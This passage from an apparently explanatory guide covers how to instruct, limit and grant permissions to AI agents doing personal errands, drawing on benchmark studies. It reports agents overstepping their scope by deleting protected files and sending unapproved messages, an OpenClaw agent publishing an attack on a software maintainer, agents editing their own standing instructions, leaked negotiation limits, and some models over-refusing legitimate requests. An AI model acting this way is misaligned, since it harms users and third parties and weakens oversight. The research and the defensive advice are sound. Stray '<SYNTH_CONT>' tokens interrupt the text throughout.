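Qu and colleagues interpret the result as a warning to people who design tests. They argue that when the instruction spells out the scope, the agent stops working out the boundaries for itself and merely matches its actions against the text. A test that states the scope would therefore make agents look more careful than they are. A user could see the same result as good news, since a few sentences prevented most of the overreach.

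Both readings fit the data, but they lead to different expectations about anything the statement doesn't mention. Suppose a user writes "delete only temporary files", and the agent notices that the folder is shared with a former colleague. An agent that takes the sentence as a sign of how far the user wants it to go would leave the sharing settings alone, while one that only matches wording might change them, because the sentence is about deleting. An experimenter could tell which reading is right by keeping the statement and adding a temptation it doesn't cover, but Qu and colleagues only compared the whole statement with no statement.

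Their results give some evidence against the strongest version of their reading. Without the statement, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 still stayed within bounds in 63 of the 76 scenarios. It either inferred those boundaries from something else or had no tendency to cross them, so its restraint in those scenarios did not depend on matching a declaration.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers chose the 76 scenarios by hand. In a larger set of 500, they varied how explicitly the scope was stated, along with four other features, such as the style of the request and the number of distracting files. With GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, the overreach rate in the larger set was 14.4% when the instruction gave no scope, 12.2% with a hint in a project file and 11.8% with an explicit exclusion. The 2.6-point difference between the highest and lowest rates could easily be due to chance.

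Qu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the variation in the other features. But they varied those features evenly, which by itself shouldn't shrink an average difference. It seems more likely that the 76 scenarios were unusually sensitive to the statement, and they describe the larger effect as an upper bound for such cases. When they repeated the test with a differently generated version of the small set, MiniMax's overreach without the statement was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

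An explicit exclusion can also fail. In one run that had one, an agent deleted a database file the company had to keep for compliance and a file marked "do not delete". It described the folder as temporary leftovers.

Changing the harness had a larger effect than changing the wording. On the 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, another harness for coding agents. OpenHands' overreach rates exclude runs that exceeded the time limit. Agents in OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks. Qu and colleagues attribute the lower overreach to agents in OpenHands asking before they continue, but the team had turned off its confirmation setting for the test, so the exact cause is unclear.

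### From command lines to personal errands

Most of this evidence comes from agents that type commands into a computer. In AM-Bench, 8 of the 48 tasks involve communication or planning, such as finding a restaurant, scheduling a vacation and sorting email. Removing the constraints lowered the success rate in all 48 tasks, including these eight. UnderSpecBench contains only software maintenance tasks, and OverEager-Gen mainly covers files, code and passwords.

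Coding tests may underestimate how often agents send messages that nobody approved. In one breakdown of the OverEager-Gen results, overreach ranged across the four harnesses from 0% to 4% in communication tasks and from 8% to 36% in cleanup tasks. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, found much higher rates of unauthorized contact in simulated errands. They used requests that hint at sending a message but don't authorize it, such as "see what Dana thinks" about a draft that the user hasn't approved. Three models given only a one-sentence general instruction made unauthorized contact in 32% to 55% of these runs.

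Olieslagers and colleagues work for Wajo, which sells a personal assistant that did better in the same test, and they wrote the requests as traps. Their rates therefore don't predict how often an agent would overreach in daily use. The contrast with OverEager-Gen still suggests that a low rate of overreach in a coding test is weak evidence of how an agent will handle email. Many everyday phrases, like "check with Dana", can mean either "write to her now" or "help me write to her".

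An experiment on cancelling services is a closer parallel to the scope statement. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested agents based on 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on a simulated website that offered customers discounts or a pause to keep them from cancelling. When the user's instructions included a sentence ruling out such offers, no agent accepted one. Without that sentence, agents based on four of the models accepted an offer or a pause.

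In the same paper, agents regularly broke a stated constraint. The standing instructions for its booking tasks tell the agent to ask before sharing two particular personal details, but agents sent such a detail without asking in 22% of episodes. The difference may be that refusing a discount helps the agent finish the cancellation, while asking for consent interrupts the booking.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents recognize obvious but unstated limits from their surroundings, using 205 simulated tasks modeled on iPhone functions. For example, a request to delete old documents to free up space implicitly excludes current projects and files without a backup, and the agent can discover which files those are. The best of 16 models met all the unstated requirements in 48.3% of the tasks. The researchers had discarded any task that every model they tried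 could solve, so the figure is a poor guide to performance on easy errands. Several of the models are old, and newer ones may do better.

*A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) describes how an early version of OpenClaw handled a similar request. Given deliberately vague instructions about "large files", the agent made its own assumption about what counted as large and deleted broad parts of the workspace without asking. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), the agent behaved safely in 58.9% of the audit's cases, but in none of those with ambiguous intent.

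The percentages from the coding tests probably don't carry over to personal errands, because they depend on the traps, tools and models the researchers chose. Two of the patterns are more likely to carry over. An agent can book a table or send an invitation without respecting every limit the user had in mind, and contact lists and calendars are full of near-duplicates that make a target vague. The experiments can't show how often people leave out a constraint that matters, because the researchers wrote or generated the instructions themselves.

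## Writing the instruction and saying when the agent should ask

A user who types "sort out my birthday dinner" has something definite in mind, but most of it isn't in the sentence. An agent could reasonably respond with a list of restaurants, a booked table, or an invitation to everyone in the address book. Suppose the user wants a restaurant dinner for 12 guests that costs at most $600. A good instruction settles five things:

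1. The end state, meaning what will be true when the task is finished.
2. The exact objects and people involved.
3. What must not change.
4. What the agent may decide alone.
5. What the agent should do when something is unclear.

Naming the exact objects and people deserves particular care, because a vague target did more damage in UnderSpecBench than a vague intention.

### The birthday dinner in full

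The left column of this table is the whole instruction.

| Line in the instruction | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Book a restaurant dinner for Saturday, January 23, at 7 p.m. You are done when the restaurant has confirmed in writing, the booking is in my calendar and the invitations are out. | The agent sends a list of restaurants and stops, or books the birthday itself, which falls on a Tuesday |
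| There are 12 guests plus me, so book 13 seats. | The agent books a table for 12 |
| The guests are the 12 people in my contact group "Birthday dinner". Send each of them one invitation after the restaurant confirms. | The agent writes to last year's guests, picks the wrong one of two Sams, or invites people before there is a table |
| The whole evening may cost at most $600, including drinks, tax and tip. | The agent applies the $600 to the food alone |
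| Leave everything already in my calendar as it is, and don't add or drop guests. | The agent cancels an appointment to free the evening, or shortens the guest list to fit the budget |
| Choose the restaurant yourself if it is within 30 minutes of my home, has at least two vegetarian main courses and lets me cancel for free. | The agent asks about every menu, or picks a cheap place an hour away |
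| Ask me before you pay or agree to any charge, and if no restaurant fits. Number your questions and suggest an answer to each. | The agent quietly moves the date or raises the budget when its first plan fails |
| Until I answer, keep looking but don't commit to anything new. | The agent treats silence as consent, or does nothing until morning |

These are all stated constraints, so the agent could still break them, but they also narrow its search. For example, $600 for 13 people is about $46 each, which rules out many restaurants before the agent contacts them.

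A vague phrase like "somewhere nice" can hide the fact that the user hasn't decided on a detail. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from agents' instructions in several ways. They report that phrases such as "the file" or "an appropriate color" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas a plain gap may let an agent notice that something is missing. But in AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues found that agents did better with ambiguous wording than with a gap, whichever part of the instruction was affected. Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so noticing a gap couldn't help them much. A user who will be around to answer can avoid both problems by writing "I haven't decided on the cuisine, so suggest two".

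### What precision costs

The dinner instruction takes several minutes to write and still leaves out most of what the user would object to. It doesn't forbid the agent from enrolling the user in the restaurant's loyalty program, telling the guests how old the user is turning, or accepting a free cake in return for a photo of the party. No user could list every such act, and trying to might take longer than booking the table.

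Rules can also conflict. Suppose the user is on a plane when a restaurant offers to hold its last large table for one hour in return for a $100 deposit. The agent can't both secure the table and ask before paying. The last line of the instruction already settles this case, and the user loses the table. A user who would rather have the table could write "you may pay a refundable deposit of up to $100 if you can't reach me".

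Each added requirement also makes it more likely that no restaurant fits. If each of five unrelated requirements rules out half the restaurants in town, about 1 in 32 meets all five. If none fits, the agent has to ignore a requirement, give up or ask, so a longer list can lead to more questions.

Questions also take time. A user who answers 15 questions about the dinner has done much of the planning they meant to delegate, and an agent that waits for each answer can miss the chance to book a table.

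### Rules and a statement of purpose

A user can cover some of what the rules leave out by explaining what the task is for. In the dinner instruction, this could be one sentence: "I want everyone to be able to talk to each other, and I want to treat my friends." An agent could infer from this that it should avoid a bar with a live band and shouldn't ask the guests to share the bill, although no rule mentions either.

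The agent might use the purpose to override a rule. For example, it might book a private room for $750 because the room would suit the conversation better than a $600 table in the main dining room. The user can prevent this by adding "use this to choose between options that meet the rules, never to relax a rule".

Detailed rules, such as a $600 limit on the bill, are easier to check afterwards. A statement of purpose covers more situations but relies more on the model's judgment, which was uneven in OverEager-Gen and *Implicit Intelligence*. Neither experiment compared the two approaches. Until someone does, it seems sensible to write firm rules against the few mistakes that would be serious and rely on the purpose for the rest.

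AI developers face the same choice when they write general guidance for their models. In the October 2025 version of its guidance, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. It treats mistakes in carrying out a correctly understood task as a separate risk, which models can reduce by controlling side effects and staying within bounds. In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI adds that it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. The main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) for the August 18, 2026 update to the Model Spec concern teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own abilities, rather than when to ask.

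Anthropic relies more on judgment in its constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should think and act. In the January 2026 version, it asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to respect standards that users expect but don't state. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay of waiting for a person, such as making reversible choices, and should take special care before destructive actions.

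Under either company's guidance, an agent should probably choose between two equally good tables without asking, but should ask which Sam to invite if it can't find out. The guidance shapes how the companies train their models, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will behave this way every time.

### How often agents ask, and how much the answers help

Pu and colleagues measured how much a user's answers help an agent. They took tasks from three existing test collections, deleted one or two details from each instruction, and ran the resulting 285 variants with and without a tool for asking the user. A language model played the user and answered only questions about the deleted details.

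The table shows the results on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that tests whether agents can choose and use the right software tools. An agent counts as succeeding on a variant if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Success without asking | Success with asking | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | 63% |
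| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 50% |

With complete instructions, the same models had succeeded on 87% to 100% of the tasks, so answers recovered about half the loss or more. The researchers' selection of tasks exaggerates the loss. They kept only tasks that three strong models could solve with complete instructions, and half the variants were ones that agents in a trial had always failed without the missing detail.

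Asking helped much less in the other two collections. In simulated office work, it added 4 to 7 percentage points, even though GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of its attempts. In programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. The other three models asked in at most 12% of their attempts and gained at most 4 points. These models date from 2025, so current models may have different rates.

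Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, tested newer models on tasks closer to those a personal agent would do. The 516 tasks use simulated versions of everyday apps, such as Amazon, Spotify and the payment app Venmo. Each task contains at least one problem that only the user can resolve: the request fits several options, it has become impossible, or the agent needs the user's confirmation. In one task, the user's brother asks the user to buy him some things and sends the money, but the amount doesn't match the total price. An agent that points this out learns that the brother forgot to mention a shredder.

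A run counted as a success only if the agent reached the right result and asked every question it needed to. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in 48.6% of tasks. It did worse at recognizing that a request fitted several options (50.0%) than at handling impossible requests (61.8%) or getting confirmation (60.8%). It succeeded in 35.7% of tasks that combined two or three problems.

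For GPT-5.5, Chen and colleagues also varied how the agent got the answers:

| What the agent received | Success |
|---|---|
| No answers, because the simulated user refused to give any | 12.8% |
| Answers to the questions it asked | 41.8% |
| All the answers at the start | 78.1% |

Only the middle row also required the agent to ask the right questions, so the three figures aren't strictly comparable. The gap between 41.8% and 78.1% is still large enough to suggest that users should write down what they already know instead of waiting for the agent to ask. But they can't do this for everything, because someone who mistypes an email address or wants a shirt that has sold out doesn't know there is a question to answer.

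In successful runs the agents asked all the expected questions, but in failed runs they asked only 37% to 40% of them. Some agents didn't notice that information was missing, and others noticed but made it up. A few asked a question too vague for the user to answer usefully, or got a good answer and then forgot an earlier requirement. For example, if the user answers "Italian is fine" about the dinner, an agent might book an Italian restaurant but forget that the booking must allow free cancellation.

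A correct result doesn't show that the agent understood the request either. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tested agents that follow a person's first-person view and choose items on websites, and it included 28 tasks with an ambiguous request. It reviewed 78 successful runs by four models and found that in 69 of them, the agent had guessed correctly while at least two plausible readings still called for different items. A user who sees the right Sam on the guest list might therefore trust the agent too much, and the agent could get the next ambiguous name wrong.

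Agents can also make the opposite mistake and ask when they already have the information they need. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) introduced ClarifyBench, which includes complete, ambiguous and impossible requests in areas such as travel and file management. An ordinary agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, asked an average of 2.68 questions for ambiguous requests and 2.15 for complete ones, so its questions were a poor sign that information was missing.

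### Which questions are worth an interruption

Agents can sometimes find the answer in the user's own data. In an example from Suri and colleagues, a user asks an agent to "call Alex from work". The user has two contacts called Alex, but only one has a work number, so a question would waste the user's time. When the same user asks the agent to text Maya, who has a home and a work number, the agent uses the default number without asking, and it is the wrong one.

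Suri and colleagues built an agent that calculates which question would help most. It first lists the actions that fit the request. Suppose the dinner user has two friends called Sam and hasn't said which of three dates to put on Sam's invitation. If all six possible invitations are equally likely, the agent's best guess has a 1/6 chance of being right. Learning the date would raise that chance to 1/2, a gain of 1/3, while learning which Sam would raise it only to 1/3, a gain of 1/6, so the agent asks about the date first. It subtracts a penalty from the score of any question about a detail it has already raised, and if no remaining question scores high enough, it acts on its best guess.

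With GPT-4o, this method reduced the number of questions the agent asked about ambiguous requests from 2.68 to 1.39 per task and raised the share of fully correct actions from 42.9% to 59.7%. But the agent still asked an average of 1.08 questions when the request was complete.

The calculation accounts for how likely a mistake is, but not how much it would matter. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes the stakes by weighing the expected benefit of an answer against the user's effort in answering. In tests that included flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

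A user can apply the same idea with rough estimates. Suppose the user would pay $3 to avoid an interruption. A 10% chance of choosing the wrong dessert, which would cost $5 to fix, is an expected loss of 50 cents, so the agent should choose without asking. A 10% chance of losing a $200 deposit is an expected loss of $20, so the agent should ask.

Telling the agent how available the user is can also change how often it asks. Pu and colleagues added one of three notes to Claude Sonnet 4.5's standing instructions and ran it 300 times with each on the MCP-Atlas variants. Told that the user was waiting to answer and that it shouldn't guess, the agent asked 266 questions and earned 64.9% of the available partial credit. Told that the user was a busy executive to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and earned 56.0%. Without any note, it asked 186 and earned 62.6%.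 For an errand where small mistakes do little harm, the fewer interruptions under the executive note may be worth the lower score.

Grouping questions into one message reduces interruptions but also causes problems. Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for faults in the agents' questions, and the most common fault it found was packing several questions into one. Chen and colleagues also saw agents ask several things at once and then match the answers to the wrong questions. The dinner instruction therefore tells the agent to number its questions and suggest an answer to each, so the user can reply "1 yes, 2 no". Neither team tested whether numbering prevents the mix-ups.

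### Instructions that apply to every task

Many agents also have *standing instructions*, which the harness adds to every task. OpenClaw keeps some of them in a file called SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character. A line in such a file can affect how the agent acts in situations the line's author never considered, and one OpenClaw agent may have attacked a stranger for this reason.

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free charting library that volunteers maintain and programmers download about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, declined the contribution. He explains, in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), that the project accepts new code only if a human who understands the changes is involved. He had also set this job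 aside for beginners to learn from. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, published the operator's statement and the agent's SOUL.md. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment on one of its contributions, the operator usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". According to the statement, the operator neither ordered the attack nor read it before the agent published it. The agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's data but not Shambaugh.

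The file contains little about what the agent may do to other people. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions, not back down when it is right, work things out for itself and ask only if it is stuck. Its one firm rule forbids leaking private information and, in cruder words, being obnoxious. The rule ends with "Everything else is fair game", which leaves the agent's scope almost unlimited. After the rejection, the agent could still write a blog post, so it wasn't stuck and nothing in the file required it to ask first.

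Several of these lines would do little harm in a private chat. "Have strong opinions" makes an assistant less evasive when its user wants advice. But the harness added the same line when the agent was writing publicly about a stranger. A user can limit the effect by saying where a line applies, such as "be blunt with me, and polite and brief with everyone else".

The operator may not have written all of the file. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md invites the agent to update it, and the operator didn't know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared or changed. The file also included an instruction to inform the user of any change, but that was only another stated constraint. A user can make the file read-only to prevent the agent from changing its standing instructions with its ordinary file tools.

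Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent. As evidence for the first explanation, he notes that the contribution, the attack and a later apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity, and that the long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have written them. But the operator is anonymous, could have invented the file, and left the agent running for six days after the attack. The only activity logs available are of what the agent did on GitHub.

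Even if the agent acted alone, we can't tell from one incident which line in its file caused the attack, or whether any line did. In a post written before anyone had seen that file, Shambaugh suggested that OpenClaw's default advice to have opinions and "be resourceful before asking" could have been enough to cause it. Someone could test this by giving one copy of the agent the default file and another MJ Rathbun's file, then rejecting many contributions from each.

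The same default advice would conflict with the user's instruction for the birthday dinner. If no restaurant fits, the user has told the agent to ask, but the default advice encourages it to look for a way around the problem first, perhaps by moving the dinner to Sunday. The user can remove the conflict by adding one line to the standing file: "If a task tells you to ask me, ask, even if you can think of another way."

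## Limiting what the agent may spend or promise

The dinner instruction tells the agent to ask before it pays or agrees to any charge, but that is only a stated constraint. The user could instead let the agent pay small amounts alone and have software enforce the limit. That requires separating three powers that "book a table" runs together:

- **Discussing** a price means asking about menus, dates and terms without settling anything.
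- **Agreeing** means accepting terms on the user's behalf, such as a minimum spend or a cancellation fee.
- **Paying** means moving the user's money.

### Why a card limit doesn't stop a promise

Suppose a restaurant offers to hold a table for 13 if the user accepts a fee of $50 for every empty seat. The agent replies, "Yes, that's fine." It has spent nothing, but the user could owe $650 if the party doesn't come. A $150 limit on the agent's card doesn't prevent this, because the card company checks the limit only when someone requests a payment. If the restaurant later tries to charge $650, the card company will refuse, but the restaurant can still bill the user. The Davos sponsorship also began with a written promise and no payment.

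Whether such an email binds the user depends on the law and the circumstances. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a report on an experimental marketplace run by agents, says that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". Even a user who would win in court would first have to dispute the commitment with the restaurant.

Software can easily block a payment, but it has more trouble telling discussion from agreement, because both happen by email and a phrase like "That sounds good" could be either. The most reliable method is to let the agent draft replies but not send them once a restaurant has quoted terms, so that the user sends any acceptance. The harness could also add a fixed sentence to every message, such as "Only Maria can accept charges, and she will do so herself." This wouldn't stop the agent from writing "yes", but it would give the restaurant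 a reason not to rely on that answer.

When the agent makes a payment, it may also be agreeing to terms. A booking page that takes a $150 deposit usually has a box for accepting the restaurant's terms, which may include the $50 fee. The agent should therefore pay deposits only to restaurants whose terms the user has already read.

### How an enforced spending limit works

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for payments by agents. Version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the user is away, came out on April 28, 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

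The user's authorization takes the form of a *mandate*, a digitally signed record of what the agent may do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses one mandate for the items and another for the payment. A purchase in the user's absence works roughly like this:

1. The agent proposes limits, and the user approves them on a screen controlled by ordinary code instead of a language model. This produces a signed "open" mandate.
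2. The agent finds something to buy, and the merchant signs the details of the order.
3. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that particular purchase and presents it together with the open one.
4. The provider of the user's card or wallet checks the payment against the limits, and the merchant checks the items. If either check fails, the purchase doesn't go through.
5. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

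AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text in a web page or email to manipulate the model. It treats every agent as a potential attacker, so the checks have to work even when the agent tries to get around them.

Amazon's equivalent, AgentCore payments, uses *payment sessions*, each with an expiry time and an optional spending limit. In *Create a payment session*, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives an example that allows $100 over 60 minutes. Once the time or money runs out, the system denies further payments.

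A plugin connects these sessions to OpenClaw. AWS's *Build OpenClaw agents that transact with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, written with the OpenClaw Foundation, explains that a person creates the session and has to type "approve" in a separate terminal. The plugin gives the agent only two tools, one to check the session and one to pay for content. The agent can't create or extend a session.

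| Limit | AP2 | AgentCore payments with OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | Amount range in the payment mandate | Ceiling in the plugin's settings |
| Total cap | Budget, for a mandate the agent can use repeatedly | Maximum spend of the session |
| Permitted recipients | List of allowed payees | List in the plugin's settings |
| Expiry | Expiry time and permitted payment dates | Expiry time of the session |
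| Record | Limits signed by the user, plus signed receipts | Session status, plus logs if someone has set them up |

How well a limit works depends partly on where it is stored. AWS keeps the session total on its own servers, while the plugin's ceiling and list of recipients can be stored in a settings file on the machine that runs OpenClaw. An agent that can edit that file and restart the program might be able to raise the ceiling or add recipients. The plugin also has a setting that allows payments to any recipient, which helps an agent that looks for new services but removes the protection of the recipient list.

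AP2 has weak points too. A manipulated agent might try to use one authorization for two purchases at once. The protocol tells developers to prevent this in the agent's ordinary code, but it doesn't require payment companies to reject the duplicate, only permits them to. If nobody catches it, a $150 authorization could cost $300. The documentation also gives the cap per payment in cents but names no unit for the total cap, and its example of a total looks like dollars. A developer who assumed cents and entered 60000 for $600 could authorize $60,000.

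A signed record can help the user or the merchant in a dispute. If an agent pays $200 against a $150 limit, the record shows that the user never authorized the payment. If the agent pays $150 to the wrong restaurant on the list, the record suggests that the user did authorize it. AP2 leaves the rules for settling such disputes to others.

Neither system is sure to work for a birthday dinner yet. AP2 works only if the restaurant and the payment provider support it. AWS's *Agents that transact* describes the first use of AgentCore payments as buying access to online services, typically for less than a dollar. A user can cap total spending today with a prepaid card loaded with $150, but usually can't restrict the card to chosen recipients.

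### The largest possible loss from the dinner

Suppose the agent has the details of a card with $5,000 of available credit and can send email. The user wants to spend at most $600 on the evening, allow deposits of up to $150, and give the agent no authority to sign anything. The table shows the most the user could lose if every payment were wasted and none were refunded.

| Limits that software enforces | Most the agent can pay | Most it can promise |
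|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | No fixed maximum |
| $150 per payment | $5,000, in at least 34 payments | No fixed maximum |
| $600 in total | $600, possibly in one payment | No fixed maximum |
| $150 per payment and $600 in total | $600, in at least four payments | No fixed maximum |
| $150 in total | $150 | No fixed maximum |
| $150 in total, and the agent can only draft acceptances | $150 | Nothing |

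The cap per payment doesn't reduce the largest possible loss on its own, because the agent can still pay 33 deposits of $150 and one of $50. It does slow the loss, which helps if the user gets an alert for each payment. The total cap limits spending the most, and it can be much lower than $600 because the user will pay most of the bill at the table and the agent only needs enough for the deposit.

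An agent with a $150 card could still reserve tables at three restaurants and fail to cancel two of them. That would cost $1,300 if the restaurants charged $50 for each of the 26 empty seats. Only the last row rules this out, assuming the agent pays deposits only where the user has read the terms and found no further fees.

If the user only writes these limits into the instruction, the worst case is still the one in the first row, although the likely loss is much smaller.

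A tight cap also blocks some good bookings. If a restaurant asks for $15 a seat, $195 in total, the agent's payment will fail even if the user would have been happy to pay. Raising the cap to $200 would avoid this but add $50 to the largest possible loss.

### How well agents keep to a budget when they bargain

Enforced limits matter more if agents often exceed the budgets in their instructions. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI buyers bargain with AI sellers over the prices of 50 real products, drawn from electronics, vehicles and homes. Nine models played both roles against one another in negotiations of up to 30 rounds. Each buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price down to 20% below the seller's cost, and was told to reject any deal above its budget.

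Buyer agents went over budget in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases, depending on the model. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator overall but still exceeded its budget in 2.73% of cases. All the violations occurred when the budget was below the retail price, and two of the five budget levels were so low that the seller couldn't have made a profit. A user with a realistic budget would probably see fewer violations. The models are also old by now.

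Newer models still differ in how well they follow the rules of a negotiation. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models through the same 1,800 simulated negotiations against a programmed opponent rather than another language model. Each model had a price limit it was not allowed to cross, and in some negotiations no acceptable deal existed. The leading models almost always closed a deal when one was possible, but they differed in the prices they got and how well they complied with the constraints.

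#### Instructions and model strength in Project Deal

For Anthropic's experiment, Claude interviewed 69 employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each agent received $100 to spend and then traded real belongings with the others without consulting its user. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

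In two of the market's four runs, the researchers randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, which was Anthropic's strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so these differences were sizable. But people hardly noticed them, rating the fairness of deals by the two models at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale.

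Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had set higher asking prices, and the difference shrank to about $1 once Anthropic accounted for that. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, which could easily be due to chance.

Instructions may still matter. The evidence about models is stronger because the researchers assigned them at random, while participants chose their own bargaining style. With 69 people, the experiment could also have missed an effect of a dollar or two. And the agents were trading among colleagues, where hard bargaining may have gained less than it would at a car dealership.

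One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The purchase could have passed every check on price and recipient, because a spending limit caps how much a mistake can cost but doesn't ensure that a purchase is sensible.

### Whether to tell the agent the real maximum

An agent that knows the most its user will pay can reject offers above that limit and accept others without asking. But it may also reveal the limit or agree to a price too close to it. Zhu and colleagues saw both problems. With generous budgets, some buying agents paid more than the listed retail price. In the conversations the researchers examined, this often happened after the seller asked for the budget early on and the buyer disclosed it, despite an instruction not to unless necessary.

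Buyers also got smaller discounts as their budgets grew, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the best and worst budget levels. Zhu and colleagues think agents with plenty of money accept the first price they can afford. But part of the gap may arise simply because a buyer with a very low budget can only accept a large discount, which makes its deals look well negotiated.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested newer models against opponents who tried to get information out of them. The paper illustrates the problem with a used-car sale in which the owner's secret minimum is $12,000. When asked for the lowest acceptable price, the agent reveals that figure, then accepts $11,500. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates bills by phone.

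Nine of the 13 models kept most secrets while still doing what their users asked. On new test cases, these models revealed something they should have withheld in 18% of conversations, including a private limit in 9%. Three other models leaked in only 1% of conversations but refused or failed to carry out legitimate requests in 82%. Li and Shi also tried a list of rules about loyalty to the user and found that reducing leaks tended to increase refusals.

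An agent can reveal its spending limit without stating it. In a sample conversation from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer with $56 offers $25 and adds that this is "still under my budget", so the seller learns that the buyer can pay more. Even an opening offer can hint at the budget. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) required every simulated buyer to open at 25% to 30% of the list price, whatever its budget, because the seller might otherwise have identified the richest buyer in the first round.

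The surest way to keep a figure secret is to leave it out of the agent's context. For the dinner, the user could change the $600 line to "You may consider offers of up to $500 for the whole evening. If nothing fits, ask me." This instruction is truthful and leaves the last $100 for the user to decide on. Suppose a restaurant has two all-inclusive group menus, at $38 and $46 a head. For 13 people, they come to $494 and $598. If the restaurant knows about the $600, it has little reason to mention the cheaper menu, which would save the user $104.

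The lower figure has drawbacks. If the best restaurant charges $560, the table may be gone before the user can answer. A figure that is far too low could also backfire. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, tight budgets led weaker models to exceed the limit or keep haggling until the 30 rounds ran out. Every buyer in that experiment was given its true limit, so the results don't show how much a user gains by naming a lower one. The agent may also find the real figure elsewhere, such as in an email to a friend or in its notes from last year's party.

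For something with a fixed price, such as a concert ticket, the user gains little by hiding the real maximum from the agent and may as well state it. When the seller can adjust the price, it is probably better to give the agent a lower limit and let it come back to ask for more.

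## Choosing permissions and approvals

A spending cap protects the user's money, but the dinner agent also needs access to the user's email, calendar and contacts, and it can do harm with those without spending any money. For each account, the user chooses what the agent may do and whether it has to ask first.

### From reading to acting freely

The table runs from the least access to the most.

| Level | In the dinner job | Cost to the user | Harm that remains |
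|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | The agent checks the calendar and suggests restaurants | Writing every message and making the booking | The agent sees private mail and may misreport it |
| Draft only | It also writes the inquiries and the 12 invitations | Reading and sending each draft | The user sends a bad draft without reading it |
| Act after approval | It sends each message once the user agrees | An interruption per action, and delays while the user is busy | The user approves a bad action without reading it |
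| Act freely within an allowlist | It writes to chosen restaurants and the 12 guests without asking | Making the list, and adding to it when a new restaurant turns up | A person on the list gets the wrong message, or the same one ten times |
| Act freely | It writes to anyone | Almost nothing beforehand | Anything the accounts make possible |

A person has the last word whether an agent can only draft or can act after approval, but only an agent that acts after approval has a way to send messages. The harness stops it from sending one until the user agrees. If the approval screen also offers to allow all similar actions, one click can move the agent from the third row to the fifth.

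Read-only access also has a security benefit. In Bloomberg's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer says it is risky to combine access to private data, exposure to content from outsiders, and the ability to communicate externally. An inbox alone provides the first two. If the agent can't send email and has no other way to send data out, such as a browser, a malicious email telling it to forward the user's tax documents achieves little.

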